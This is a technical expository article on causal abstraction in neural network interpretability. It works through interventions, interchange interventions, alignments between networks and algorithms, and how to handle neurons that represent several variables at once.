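# Causal abstraction when neurons are shared between variables

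## Networks and algorithms as causal models

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a more complicated system works internally. In AI research, the system is usually a neural network, and the algorithm is a hypothesis about how the network performs a task. Causal abstraction is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the internals of trained networks as procedures a person can follow.

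Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every internal value exactly. Yet Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a language model in full, as a single composite function, and still have no explanation of its behaviour in a particular context. Inputs and outputs alone don't explain the behaviour either, because many different procedures produce the same answers. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) look for a description between these two levels, simpler than the weights but still faithful to what happens inside the network, since an unfaithful description would be only a plausible story.

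Decoding a quantity from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it, either. Millière and Buckner compare it to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Good equipment might manage this, but nothing in the pond uses the word. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, one has to change the quantity and observe the effect. The mathematics for doing this came from general work on causality, which researchers have also applied to weather patterns, brains and epidemics. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to neural networks, which are unusually easy to study this way because an experimenter can measure and alter every variable exactly.

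### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A solution assigns a value to every variable so that all the mechanisms are satisfied. If the dependencies contain no cycles, there is exactly one solution. It can be found by starting with the variables that depend on no others and working forward, which is the same as running the computation.

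In an example from Geiger and colleagues, X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is True or False. The mechanism of X is the constant 0, and the mechanism of Y returns True if X is greater than 5 and False otherwise. The solution is therefore X = 0, Y = False.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we fix X at 7, Y becomes True because X influences Y. If we fix Y at True, X stays at 0 because Y does not influence X, and the model never produces this combination without an intervention. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, because the actual input overwrites the placeholder 0 in X's mechanism.

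### One task, an algorithm and a network

The standard test case in this literature is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is True if the two objects are equal in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. For example, (pentagon, square, triangle, square) gives True because both pairs are unequal, while (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) gives False because only the first pair is equal. Psychologists have long used the task to study reasoning about relations. It suits causal abstraction because there is an obvious way to solve it.

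As a causal model, that obvious algorithm has seven variables. Four of them, X₁ to X₄, hold the objects. Two intermediate variables hold the results of the first comparisons, and Z holds the answer:

- Y₁ is True if X₁ = X₂, and False otherwise.
- Y₂ is True if X₃ = X₄, and False otherwise.
- Z is True if Y₁ = Y₂, and False otherwise.

A feed-forward network fits the same format. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is the usual calculation: a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, followed by an activation function. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a small network that solves the task when the objects are the digits 0 and 1. It has thirteen variables: four inputs N₁ to N₄, two hidden layers of four neurons each (here A₁ to A₄ and B₁ to B₄), and an output O. The activation function is ReLU, which leaves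 positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The mechanisms are:

- A₁ = ReLU(N₁ − N₂), A₂ = ReLU(N₂ − N₁), A₃ = ReLU(N₃ − N₄), A₄ = ReLU(N₄ − N₃)
- B₁ = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄), B₂ = ReLU(A₃ + A₄ − A₁ − A₂), B₃ = ReLU(A₁ + A₂), B₄ = ReLU(A₃ + A₄)
- O = ReLU(B₁ + B₂ − 0.99B₃ − 0.99B₄)

An output of 0 means True and a positive output means False. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the only active neuron in the first hidden layer is A₄, with the value 1. In the second layer, B₂ and B₄ are 1 and the other two are 0, so O = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means False. A hard intervention works as it did with two variables. If we fix A₄ at 0 and leave the input alone, the rest of the network computes as though the second pair were equal, so everything after A₄ becomes 0 and the answer changes to True.

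### What it takes for an algorithm to describe a network

Call the network L, the low-level model, and the algorithm H, the high-level model. Write Run(L, i) for the complete set of values in L after an intervention i. To compare the two models we need two translations. The first, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The central requirement of causal abstraction is that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

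τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

For an algorithm to be a causal abstraction of a network, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. Computer hardware and the assembly code it runs are a familiar example. If we change the bits that store a number and let the machine continue, the outcome should match what the program would do with the new number, even though the program leaves out most of what the circuits do.

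Neither translation has to cover everything in the network. Some of the network's states may correspond to nothing in the algorithm, but every state of the algorithm must correspond to something in the network. When i only supplies an input, the equation requires the two models to give the same answer. Most of what the equation requires, though, concerns interventions on the variables between input and output. Geiger and colleagues write in their paper on computational explanation that when the equation holds, the models agree on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones. They propose this as an account of what it is for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, uses the same condition as its criterion for whether a description such as "this head implements copying" is correct of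 part of a language model.

### Interchange interventions

We can set Y₂ to True in the algorithm, but applying the equation to a trained network is harder because we don't know in advance which activations stand for True. An interchange intervention uses values from another run instead. We choose a base input and a source input, run the model on the source, and record the values of certain variables. We then run the model on the base while holding those variables at the recorded values. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the operation this way for both symbolic programs and networks. For networks, many researchers call it activation patching.

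Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with the following pair of inputs, taking Y₂ from the source.

| Run of the algorithm | Input | Y₁ | Y₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y₂ from the source | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | True | True |

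Both ordinary runs end in False, and the combined run ends in True. Suppose an experimenter does the same to a network, copying the values of the neurons that supposedly hold Y₂ from the source run into the other run. If the network's answer also changes to True, the copied values cannot merely have carried over the source run's final answer, because that answer was False.

Interventions of this kind can distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider a rival algorithm for the task that has one intermediate variable, a copy of the first object, and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. Both this algorithm and the one with Y₁ and Y₂ are right on every input. For the base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) and the source (square, square, triangle, triangle),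 carrying over Y₁ leaves the answer True, because the first pair is equal in both inputs. If we instead carry over the rival's copy of the first object, the copy becomes a square while the second object is still a pentagon, so the first pair is unequal and the answer changes to False.

With three shapes in four positions there are 81 possible inputs. That makes 6,561 combinations of base and source for replacing one intermediate variable, and 531,441 for replacing Y₁ and Y₂ from two separate sources. A trained network rarely matches an algorithm on every such test. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If P is the distribution from which one draws the interventions and Out picks out the answer from a complete state, then

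IIA = the probability, for i drawn from P, that Out(τ(Run(L, i))) = Out(Run(H, ω(i))).

When base and source are always the same input, this is just the ordinary agreement between the two models' answers.

An IIA score means little without a baseline. If a network solves the task perfectly, an experimenter can copy neurons that have no effect on its output and still get a score of about 56%. This is because, when base and source are drawn uniformly at random from the 81 inputs, Y₂ has the same value in both five times out of nine, and in those cases the unchanged answer is correct. IIA is also based only on final outputs and averaged over all inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes IIA as the usual way of evaluating causal abstraction, but also groups inputs by whether they can be substituted for one another, so that researchers can see where a hypothesis fails.

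### Neurons that carry more than one variable

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows which neurons hold Y₂. In the older form of the theory, each variable of the algorithm has its own separate set of neurons. Ordinary training does not ensure this separation, but the thirteen-variable network above has it because its designers chose the weights so that A₁ and A₂ depend only on the first pair, and A₃ and A₄ only on the second.

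Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they help represent several concepts. Neural network researchers were already describing this in the 1980s. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) stress both this and the converse, that one concept draws on several neurons.

For example, suppose a network stores two variables p and q, each 0 or 1, in two neurons, the first holding p + q and the second p − q. The base has p = 1 and q = 0, so its neurons hold (1, 1). The source has p = 0 and q = 1, so its neurons hold (1, −1). Taking p from the source and keeping q from the base should make both variables 0 and the neurons (0, 0). Copying the first neuron from the source changes nothing, and copying the second or both gives (1, −1), which brings over q as well. Copying neurons therefore can't transfer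 p alone, even though the network stores both variables without loss.

How common such cases are depends on how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses, one of which, the privileged bases hypothesis, is that individual neurons are the natural units. Most of the evidence for it is indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with particular neurons, but researchers have known since 2015 that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information. If the hypothesis held throughout, copying neurons would be enough.

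The linear representation hypothesis replaces neurons with linear subspaces, which are directions or flat regions in the space of a layer's activations. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. In the toy case, p lies along a diagonal direction, and half the sum of the two neurons recovers it. Much of interpretability relies on this hypothesis, including methods for erasing a concept from a network and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation to find such directions. Its practical success is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't prove that everything a network uses has this form. Networks compute non-linear functions, and doing so doesn't require them to store information linearly.

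The non-linear representation hypothesis allows information to lie in curved regions that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are represented this way. Geiger and colleagues cite one case in *Causal Abstraction*, the "onion" representations that other researchers found in simple recurrent networks. For this reason, they do not want the theory of causal abstraction to assume linearity, and would use experiments to find which units matter in a given network.

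A hard intervention is too coarse for either of the last two hypotheses because it fixes a neuron's whole value, and therefore everything that value helps represent. We therefore need to define what it means to intervene on one variable when the neurons that represent it also represent others.

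## Giving each variable its own set of neurons

The older theory of causal abstraction avoids this problem by giving each variable its own neurons, so a hard intervention on one variable's neurons does not fix any part of another variable. Researchers arrived at this rule by starting with a much looser notion of abstraction and tightening it whenever it allowed pairs of models that plainly do not match.

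### From exact transformation to strong abstraction

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the looser notion, exact transformation, in 2017. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate it and then strengthen it step by step. It applies to probabilistic models, which have background variables, such as noise, and a probability distribution over their values. Each model also comes with a list of allowed interventions, the ones the modeller cares about. As before, τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions. Here ω must cover every allowed intervention on H. It must also preserve order, so that if one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation extends the other's translation. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

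the distribution of τ(Run(L, i)) = the distribution of Run(H, ω(i)).

Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters and two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, each voter and the total vote. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the voters with the vote counts of three groups of 33, and replaces the total with a variable for who won. If the only allowed interventions are running or withholding advertisements, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one.

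The definition is too loose because the modeller can choose the distributions, the allowed interventions and ω to suit the result. For example, two unrelated models each have a single possible state if the only allowed intervention is doing nothing and each model's distribution puts all the probability on one background setting. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other if τ sends everything to the other model's state. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which requires that, for every distribution on the low-level model, some distribution on the high-level model makes the equation true. For a countable list of interventions, they show that this amounts to translating the background settings too, so that the two models agree setting by setting and the definition no longer needs probability.

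Two models can be uniform transformations of each other even if X₁ influences X₂ in only one of them. Suppose that in the first model X₂ copies X₁, and the allowed interventions fix X₁. In the second, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and the allowed interventions fix both at the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω turn "fix X₁ at 1" into "fix both at 1" when mapping the first model to the second, and do the reverse when mapping the second to the first. After any allowed intervention, the two variables are equal in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

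In another example, the high-level model is a copy of the low-level model with an added switch. The mechanisms work as in the original when the switch is 1 and do something arbitrary when it is 0. If τ maps every low-level state to a state with the switch at 1, the equation holds, even though nothing in the low-level model corresponds to the switch being 0.

Beckers and Halpern's next notion, τ-abstraction, excludes both examples. First, τ must be surjective, meaning that every state of H is the translation of some state of L, and the translation of background settings must be surjective too. Second, the modeller no longer chooses ω, because τ determines it. Write States(L, i) for all the states of L that agree with the values i fixes, whether or not the mechanisms would produce them. Then

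ω(i) = j when τ(States(L, i)) = States(H, j).

If no j satisfies this, i has no translation. In the voting example, fixing all 33 votes in a group translates into fixing the group's count. Fixing one vote at "yes" has no translation, because it rules out only a count of 0, leaving any value from 1 to 33 possible, and no hard intervention on the count does that.

A τ-abstraction can still rely on a short list of interventions. It is a strong abstraction if every hard intervention on H is the translation of some intervention on L and if the models agree after every intervention on L that has a translation.

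Beckers and Halpern give examples that fall short of this. In one, L is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, and H counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the upper count is 5,000, the left count must be at least 2,500. The two counts therefore can't be set independently.

In another example, L has three independent binary variables and H has two. H's first variable is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and its second is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. We can set either high-level variable alone. Fixing X₃ at 0 leaves all four combinations of high-level values possible, so it translates to the empty intervention, which changes nothing. But if X₃ would otherwise have been 1 and X₁ and X₂ are 0, fixing X₃ at 0 changes both high-level variables from 1 to 0.

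### Alignments and constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern's strictest notion, is a strong abstraction in which τ splits into parts, one for each high-level variable, and no two parts use the same low-level variable. They suspect people will need this notion most often, and they count all of Rubenstein and colleagues' applications as instances of it. One of these replaces the inputs and outputs of a linear system with their averages. This works only if every input has the same total effect on the outputs. Otherwise two sets of inputs with the same average could produce different average outputs.

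Geiger and colleagues state the requirement by means of an alignment. An alignment has two parts:

- a partition of the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, with one non-empty cell for each high-level variable and one further cell, possibly empty, for the unassigned variables;
- a value map for each high-level variable, which turns the values in its cell into a value of the variable and covers all of the variable's values.

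The thirteen-variable network for hierarchical equality has the following alignment with the obvious algorithm.

| Variable of the algorithm | Cell | Value map |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄ | N₁, N₂, N₃, N₄, one each | the digit itself |
| Y₁ | A₁ and A₂ | (0, 0) is True; (1, 0) and (0, 1) are False |
| Y₂ | A₃ and A₄ | the same |
| Z | O | 0 is True; a positive number is False |
| none (unassigned) | B₁, B₂, B₃, B₄ | none |

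The alignment determines both translations, τ and ω. To translate a state of the network, τ applies each value map to its cell and ignores the unassigned cell. The rule given above then determines ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if it is an exact transformation of L with this τ and ω.

The value maps for Y₁ and Y₂ leave most pairs of numbers without a meaning. Beckers and Halpern require a value map to cover every possible setting of its cell, but Geiger and colleagues do not. That freedom is useful here. Suppose we counted every pair containing a positive number as False, then fixed A₁ at 200, A₃ at 1, and A₂ and A₄ at 0. Y₁ and Y₂ would both be False, so the algorithm would answer True, but the network would output 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means False. The alignment is right for the activations the network produces on its own, but it fails for some that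 an experimenter could force on it.

Read literally, the rule for ω is also stricter than most people who use it intend. Suppose we fix B₁ at 5. Since B₁ is unassigned, every state of the algorithm remains possible, and the translation is the empty intervention. The network would therefore have to behave as if nobody had intervened, but when all four inputs are equal, fixing B₁ changes the answer from True to False. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines constructive abstraction to require agreement only after interventions that fix whole cells, as interchange interventions usually do. Under this definition, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

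### Simplifying a network in three operations

We can also start from a network and an alignment and work out what the high-level model must be. Geiger and colleagues call the result a constructive translation and show that three operations, applied in order, are enough to carry out any alignment.

Marginalization removes the unassigned variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge turns each remaining cell into a single variable, whose value is the list of all values in the cell. Value merge then groups values that the high-level model treats as one.

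Geiger and colleagues connect value merge to an example from philosophy, in which a bird has been trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because a target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Merging the shades of red into one value lets us say that the bird pecked because the target was red.

They apply the operations to a small ReLU network that computes the maximum of two positive numbers. If N₁ and N₂ are its inputs, A₁ to A₃ its hidden neurons and O its output, the mechanisms are:

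- A₁ = ReLU(N₁ − N₂), A₂ = ReLU(N₂ − N₁), A₃ = ReLU(N₁ + N₂)
- O = ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃)

For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. In general, A₁ + A₂ is the difference between the inputs and A₃ is their sum. Adding the two and halving the result gives the larger input. The simplification goes as follows:

1. Marginalize A₃. Because the inputs are positive, A₃ is simply N₁ + N₂, so O becomes ½(A₁ + A₂ + N₁ + N₂).
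2. Merge A₁ and A₂ into one variable, A*, whose value is a pair of numbers. For the inputs 5 and 3, A* is (2, 0).
3. Merge the values of A* into two, so that A* is 1 if N₁ is at least as large as N₂ and 0 otherwise. O then returns N₁ if A* is 1 and N₂ if A* is 0.

As printed, the last step in Geiger and colleagues' paper tests whether A₁ is at least 0, which is always true after a ReLU. Testing whether A₂ equals 0 instead gives the intended result.

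The final model compares the inputs and returns the larger one. It is right on every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network. However, it fails when we intervene on A*. For example, on the inputs 5 and 1, the pair is (4, 0) and A* is 1. If we copy that pair into a run on the inputs 1 and 2, the network returns ½(4 + 0 + 3) = 3.5, but the algorithm with A* set to 1 returns the first input, which is 1. No other pair would work either, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and the output on these inputs is therefore at least 1.5.

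The value merge is the mistake, because the pair records how far apart the inputs are as well as which is larger, and the output uses the distance. A merge that keeps only the sum of the pair, D, works. The high-level model then computes D as the distance between the inputs and returns ½(D + N₁ + N₂). Copying (4, 0) sets D to 4, and both models return 3.5. Both algorithms compute the maximum, but only the second describes this network, which computes it by adding the distance.

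In a smaller example from Geiger and colleagues, merging values removes a dependence altogether. S can be 0 or 1, and T can be 2 or 3. The mechanism of S is the constant 0, and the mechanism of T is S + 2, so the only solution is S = 0, T = 2. The translation merges both values of S into a single value, True, and leaves T as it is. In a constructive translation, a variable may keep its value if some low-level state corresponding to the high-level one would produce that value when everything else is held fixed. True corresponds to both S = 0, which produces T = 2, and S = 1, which produces T = 3, so T may keep either value. The new model therefore has two solutions instead of one, and T now depends only on itself. This model is a constructive translation but not a constructive abstraction. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) likewise warns that clustering too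 many values together can lose information in models learned from data.

### Does strong abstraction require separate cells?

By definition, every constructive abstraction is strong. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that the converse also holds, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. If they are right, anyone who wants to set every high-level variable independently, using only hard interventions on the low-level model, would have to use separate cells, so requiring them is not an extra assumption.

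Their examples of overlap fit the conjecture. The pixel counts share a quarter of the grid, the two "or" variables share X₃, and neither model is a strong abstraction. The same happens when L contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and H contains its kinetic and potential energy, which both depend on the mass. Fixing the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so it translates into the empty intervention on H, even though it changes both energies.

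In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a forum post on the paper, John Wentworth argued that the conjecture was probably wrong. His example was a fluid model as an abstraction of many colliding particles. We can describe the particles by listing the position and momentum of each, or by giving the density of mass and momentum at each point in space. The fluid model is a constructive abstraction of the description by location, because we can group neighbouring points into fixed cells. No such fixed grouping works for the particle-by-particle description, because particles move between regions. Wentworth reasoned that the fluid model should count as an abstraction of both descriptions, since they contain the same information.

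A later comment under the post, evidently by Wentworth, withdrew the example because the fluid model is not a τ-abstraction of the particles. The comment does not explain why, but the abstraction cannot be strong. Any free particle might enter a given region, so to guarantee a certain density there we have to fix the position of every particle, which also fixes the density everywhere else.

The comment offers a replacement based on shuffled variables. In a small version, L has two binary inputs (X₁ and X₂), a binary switch, and two other variables (Y₁ and Y₂). If the switch is off, Y₁ copies X₁ and Y₂ copies X₂. If it is on, Y₁ copies X₂ and Y₂ copies X₁. H has the same inputs, but Z₁ always copies X₁ and Z₂ always copies X₂. τ translates a state of L into a state of H by giving Z₁ and Z₂ the values of Y₁ and Y₂, swapped if the switch is on.

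This version meets the definition of strong abstraction. To set Z₁ alone, we turn the switch off and fix Y₁. Fixing Y₁ without the switch has no translation, because the value might belong to Z₁ or to Z₂. Changing the switch alone translates into the empty intervention, and it leaves Z₁ and Z₂ unchanged because τ undoes the reordering. But Z₁ and Z₂ both depend on the switch and on both copies, so this τ does not split into separate parts. No other partition of the five variables works, because Y₁ and Y₂ each depend on both inputs and the switch. The conjecture can therefore be true only if its technical conditions exclude cases like this one.

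Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, prove a version with such a condition. In their version, every strong abstraction is constructive if both models and τ are linear and effects never cancel out, including when τ combines the low-level variables.

To hold a high-level variable constant, we must fix every low-level variable it depends on. If one of those low-level variables also contributes to a second high-level variable, fixing it disturbs the second variable, even if the first has no influence on the second in H. If the first does influence the second, we can apply the same argument with the two swapped. Fixing the second then disturbs the first, even though the second cannot influence the first in a model without cycles.

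This argument doesn't apply to the switch example because the switch's effect on Y₁ and Y₂ cancels out when τ restores the order. Forbidding such cancellation is a natural candidate for the missing condition, but Massidda and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, and neural networks are not linear.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, claim to have counterexamples that are closer to neural networks. In one, two concepts lie along perpendicular directions in the space of two neurons, but the directions are tilted relative to the neurons' axes, so the concepts don't have separate neurons. But the abstraction isn't strong in Beckers and Halpern's sense either. Fixing one neuron doesn't fix either concept, and fixing both neurons fixes both concepts, so no hard intervention on the neurons sets one concept alone. Another of their examples has three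 concepts in the same two-dimensional space. The values of two concepts determine the third, so the three can't be set independently by any means.

In February 2026, Lorenz and Tull still treated the conjecture as open. They think it is appealing because Beckers and Halpern allow only hard interventions on the low-level model. They say that in their own, slightly different framework, this restriction is equivalent to having a partition. The switch example uses only hard interventions, so this equivalence also seems to need a condition against cancellation. Lorenz and Tull's notion of strong abstraction keeps all hard interventions on the high-level model but allows other kinds on the low-level one, because they expect neural networks to spread a variable over many neurons.

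### What separate cells allow and forbid

With separate cells, an experimenter can change one variable of the algorithm and let the rest respond normally. We can set Y₁ through A₁ and A₂ without touching A₃ and A₄, or take Y₁ from one source and Y₂ from another. The two pixel counts do not allow this, because they share a quarter of the grid. Beckers and Halpern note that a single count for the whole region the two halves cover gives a strong abstraction, though it loses the distinction between the halves. Separate counts for the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quarters would also work, since no two quarters share a pixel, and adding the upper-left count to each of the others gives the two original counts.

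Under this approach, no neuron can be assigned to two variables. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming of the earlier theory, because they consider overlap typical in neural networks. The earlier example of two neurons that hold p + q and p − q, where p and q are each 0 or 1, shows the problem. If we assign the first neuron to p, no value map can recover p from it, because the neuron is 1 both when only p is 1 and when only q is 1. The second neuron doesn't work either, because it is 0 whether p and q are both 0 or both 1. The same difficulty arises in a network that Geiger and colleagues built to compute a logical AND, with its two intermediate values rotated by 20 degrees.

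We could put both neurons in one cell and align it with a single variable that has four values, one for each combination of p and q. This abstraction could be perfectly accurate, but it would have no separate variables for p and q, so we could not use it to learn whether the network uses them separately. This problem arises because the partition has to divide neurons. If we described the same layer by the values of p and q instead, each would have its own cell.

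## Redescribing a network in new coordinates

In the rotated AND network, two neurons store two bits without loss, but copying neurons cannot transfer one bit alone. Geiger and colleagues give the network two input bits, X₁ and X₂, two neurons, here A₁ and A₂, and an output O. The neurons hold the bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees. With cos 20° rounded to 0.940 and sin 20° to 0.342, the mechanisms are:

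- A₁ = 0.940X₁ + 0.342X₂
- A₂ = 0.940X₂ − 0.342X₁
- O = 1 if 1.282A₁ + 0.598A₂ = 2, and 0 otherwise

The weights in the last line undo the tilt. Apart from rounding, the weighted sum is always X₁ + X₂, so O is 1 only when both bits are 1.

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and try to replace only the first bit. The first bit should become 1 and the second should stay 1, so the output should be 1.

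| Copied from the source | A₁ | A₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.342 | 0.940 | 1 | 0 |
| first neuron | 0.940 | 0.940 | 1.77 | 0 |
| second neuron | 0.342 | −0.342 | 0.23 | 0 |
| both neurons | 0.940 | −0.342 | 1 | 0 |

To get an output of 1, the neurons would have to hold 1.282 and 0.598, their values on the input (1, 1). Neither number occurs in the base run or the source run.

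Loosening the strict output test does not solve the problem, even though 1.77 is close to 2. Geiger and colleagues used a looser test in their 2023 paper on distributed alignment search, where the axes tilt the other way and the network outputs True whenever A₁ + A₂ is more than 1.8. Copying the first neuron from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) then gives 1.88 and the right answer, but only by luck. The same copy from (1, 1) gives 1.54 and the wrong answer, because the first neuron is 0.598 in that source and 0.940 in the other, although the first bit is 1 in both.

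In the 2025 version, we could fix the neurons at 1.282 and 0.598. This works for the base (0, 1), but for the base (0, 0) it gives an output of 1, when changing only the first bit should give 0. The right values for (0, 0) are 0.940 and −0.342. An intervention on the first bit alone therefore cannot set the neurons to constants, because the right values depend on what the neurons would otherwise have held.

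### Hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals

Geiger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention, from the least to the most general:

- A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.
- A soft intervention replaces it with some function of the model's variables. The function is the same whatever the old mechanism was.
- An interventional is a rule that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one.

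Every hard intervention is also a soft one, because a constant is a function. Every soft intervention is also an interventional, because an interventional may ignore the old mechanism and always return the same function.

In the earlier model, X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is True if X is greater than 5. A hard intervention can fix Y at True. A soft intervention can replace Y's mechanism with "X is at most 5". An interventional can negate Y's mechanism, whatever that mechanism is. In this model the last two have the same effect. If Y had instead tested whether X was greater than 3, the soft intervention would still give "X is at most 5", but the interventional would give "X is at most 3". Applying the soft intervention twice has the same effect as applying it once, while applying the interventional twice restores the original model.

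For one fixed model, a soft intervention can reproduce the effect of any interventional, because we can work out the new mechanism in advance and install it. The difference between the two matters when the model may already have changed, for instance through an earlier intervention. The 2023 paper called its interventions on rotated neurons "soft", but under the later definitions they are interventionals. Other researchers had already studied interventions that depend on the old mechanism, calling them parametric interventions.

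An interventional on several variables can use the old mechanisms of all of them, and the resulting model may have no solution or more than one. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the interventional sets X to 6 if Y is True and to 0 otherwise, and also negates Y's mechanism. If Y is True, X is 6, which makes Y False. If Y is False, X is 0, which makes Y True. The new model therefore has no solution. Applying the same interventional again removes the negation and leaves a model with two solutions, X = 6 with Y = True and X = 0 with Y = False.

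Changing one digit of a number is a better-behaved case. Suppose a variable's mechanism computes 472 and we set the tens digit to 9. The result is 492, with the other digits unchanged. In general, if the old mechanism computes the number n, and d is the digit of n in the place worth 10ᵖ, the interventional that sets this digit to q returns

n + (q − d) × 10ᵖ.

Here that is 472 + (9 − 7) × 10 = 492. A hard intervention that fixes the whole number at 492 would have the same effect on this input. But if the mechanism computes 318 on another input, the hard intervention still gives 492, while the interventional gives 398.

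### Which interventionals act like setting a variable

It seems natural to say that the digit interventional sets a variable, "the tens digit", even though the model has no such variable. It would be odd to say this of negation. Geiger and colleagues make the distinction precise with two laws that hard interventions obey:

- Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order.
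- When two interventions target the same variable, the later one wins, as if the earlier one had never happened.

*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that in acyclic models, any finite sequence of hard interventions is equivalent to a single one that fixes each variable in the sequence at the last value assigned to it. Assignments in a computer program work the same way, with later values overwriting earlier ones.

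The digit interventionals obey both laws. Starting from 472, setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 5 gives 495 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 1 gives 412, the same as setting it to 1 directly. We can therefore treat the digit interventionals as hard interventions on a new set of variables, one for each digit.

Negation fails the second law. If X is 0 or 1, negating its mechanism twice restores the original mechanism, but the law requires negating twice to have the same result as negating once.

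The first law can fail too. Suppose we treat the tens digit and the nearest hundred as two variables of the same number, and set the nearest hundred by replacing the number with that hundred. Starting from 472, setting the tens digit to 9 and then the nearest hundred to 500 gives 500. The reverse order gives 590, whose nearest hundred is 600, so setting the tens digit has changed the nearest hundred.

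Geiger and colleagues call a set of interventionals an intervention algebra if its members can be paired one-to-one with the hard interventions on some set of variables, such that performing paired interventions in the same sequence gives paired results.

Their representation theorem (Theorem 20) shows how the two laws generate this structure. We sort any collection of operations into groups and form all finite sequences of these operations. We count two sequences as equal exactly when the laws can turn one into the other. The laws let us swap neighbouring operations from different groups and delete the earlier of two neighbours from the same group. By the theorem, the result is an intervention algebra in which each group acts as a variable and its operations act as that variable's values.

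The proof reduces every sequence to a standard form by deleting each operation that has a later one from the same group, then sorting the rest by group in a fixed order. For example, "tens to 9, units to 5, tens to 1" becomes "tens to 1, units to 5". Two sequences are equal under the laws exactly when they have the same standard form. A standard form contains at most one operation from each group, so it is a list of variables with a value for each, and such a list is a hard intervention. Joining two sequences corresponds to performing one hard intervention after another.

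Theorem 21 extends the result to soft interventions. Any collection of soft interventions that each replace the mechanism of one variable, together with every combination of them, is an intervention algebra, because we can replace the mechanisms of two different variables in either order, and a second replacement of the same variable's mechanism erases the first. Each variable X that the collection targets has a new variable whose values are, unusually, the available mechanisms for X. Setting the new variable to one of these mechanisms gives X that mechanism.

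An intervention algebra also defines the ordering that an exact transformation must preserve. Geiger and colleagues say that one interventional, i, extends another, j, if performing j after i changes nothing. For example, setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 5 extends setting the tens digit to 9. The definition doesn't depend on which of the model's own variables are fixed, because an interventional need not fix any of them.

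*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) restates the algebraic laws but uses a weaker requirement for the parametric interventions it studies. The interventions on each model need only have some partial ordering, and ω must preserve it, as in the older definitions of exact transformation.

### Bijective translation

So far, we have started with interventionals and asked whether they correspond to variables. We can also choose new variables first, then work out which interventionals set them.

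Let F stand for all the mechanisms of the network L together. Given a complete state v, F(v) is the state in which each variable has the value that its mechanism computes from v. A solution is then a state with F(v) = v. Now let τ be a one-to-one map from the states of L onto the states of some new set of variables, and let τ⁻¹ be its inverse. The bijective translation of L under τ is a causal model, τ(L), whose mechanisms are

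F\*(w) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(w))).

To apply the new mechanisms to a state w, we convert w back into the network's own variables, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the result to the new variables. This gives F\*(w), and each new variable is set to its coordinate of F\*(w).

The translation loses nothing, since τ⁻¹ recovers the original state.

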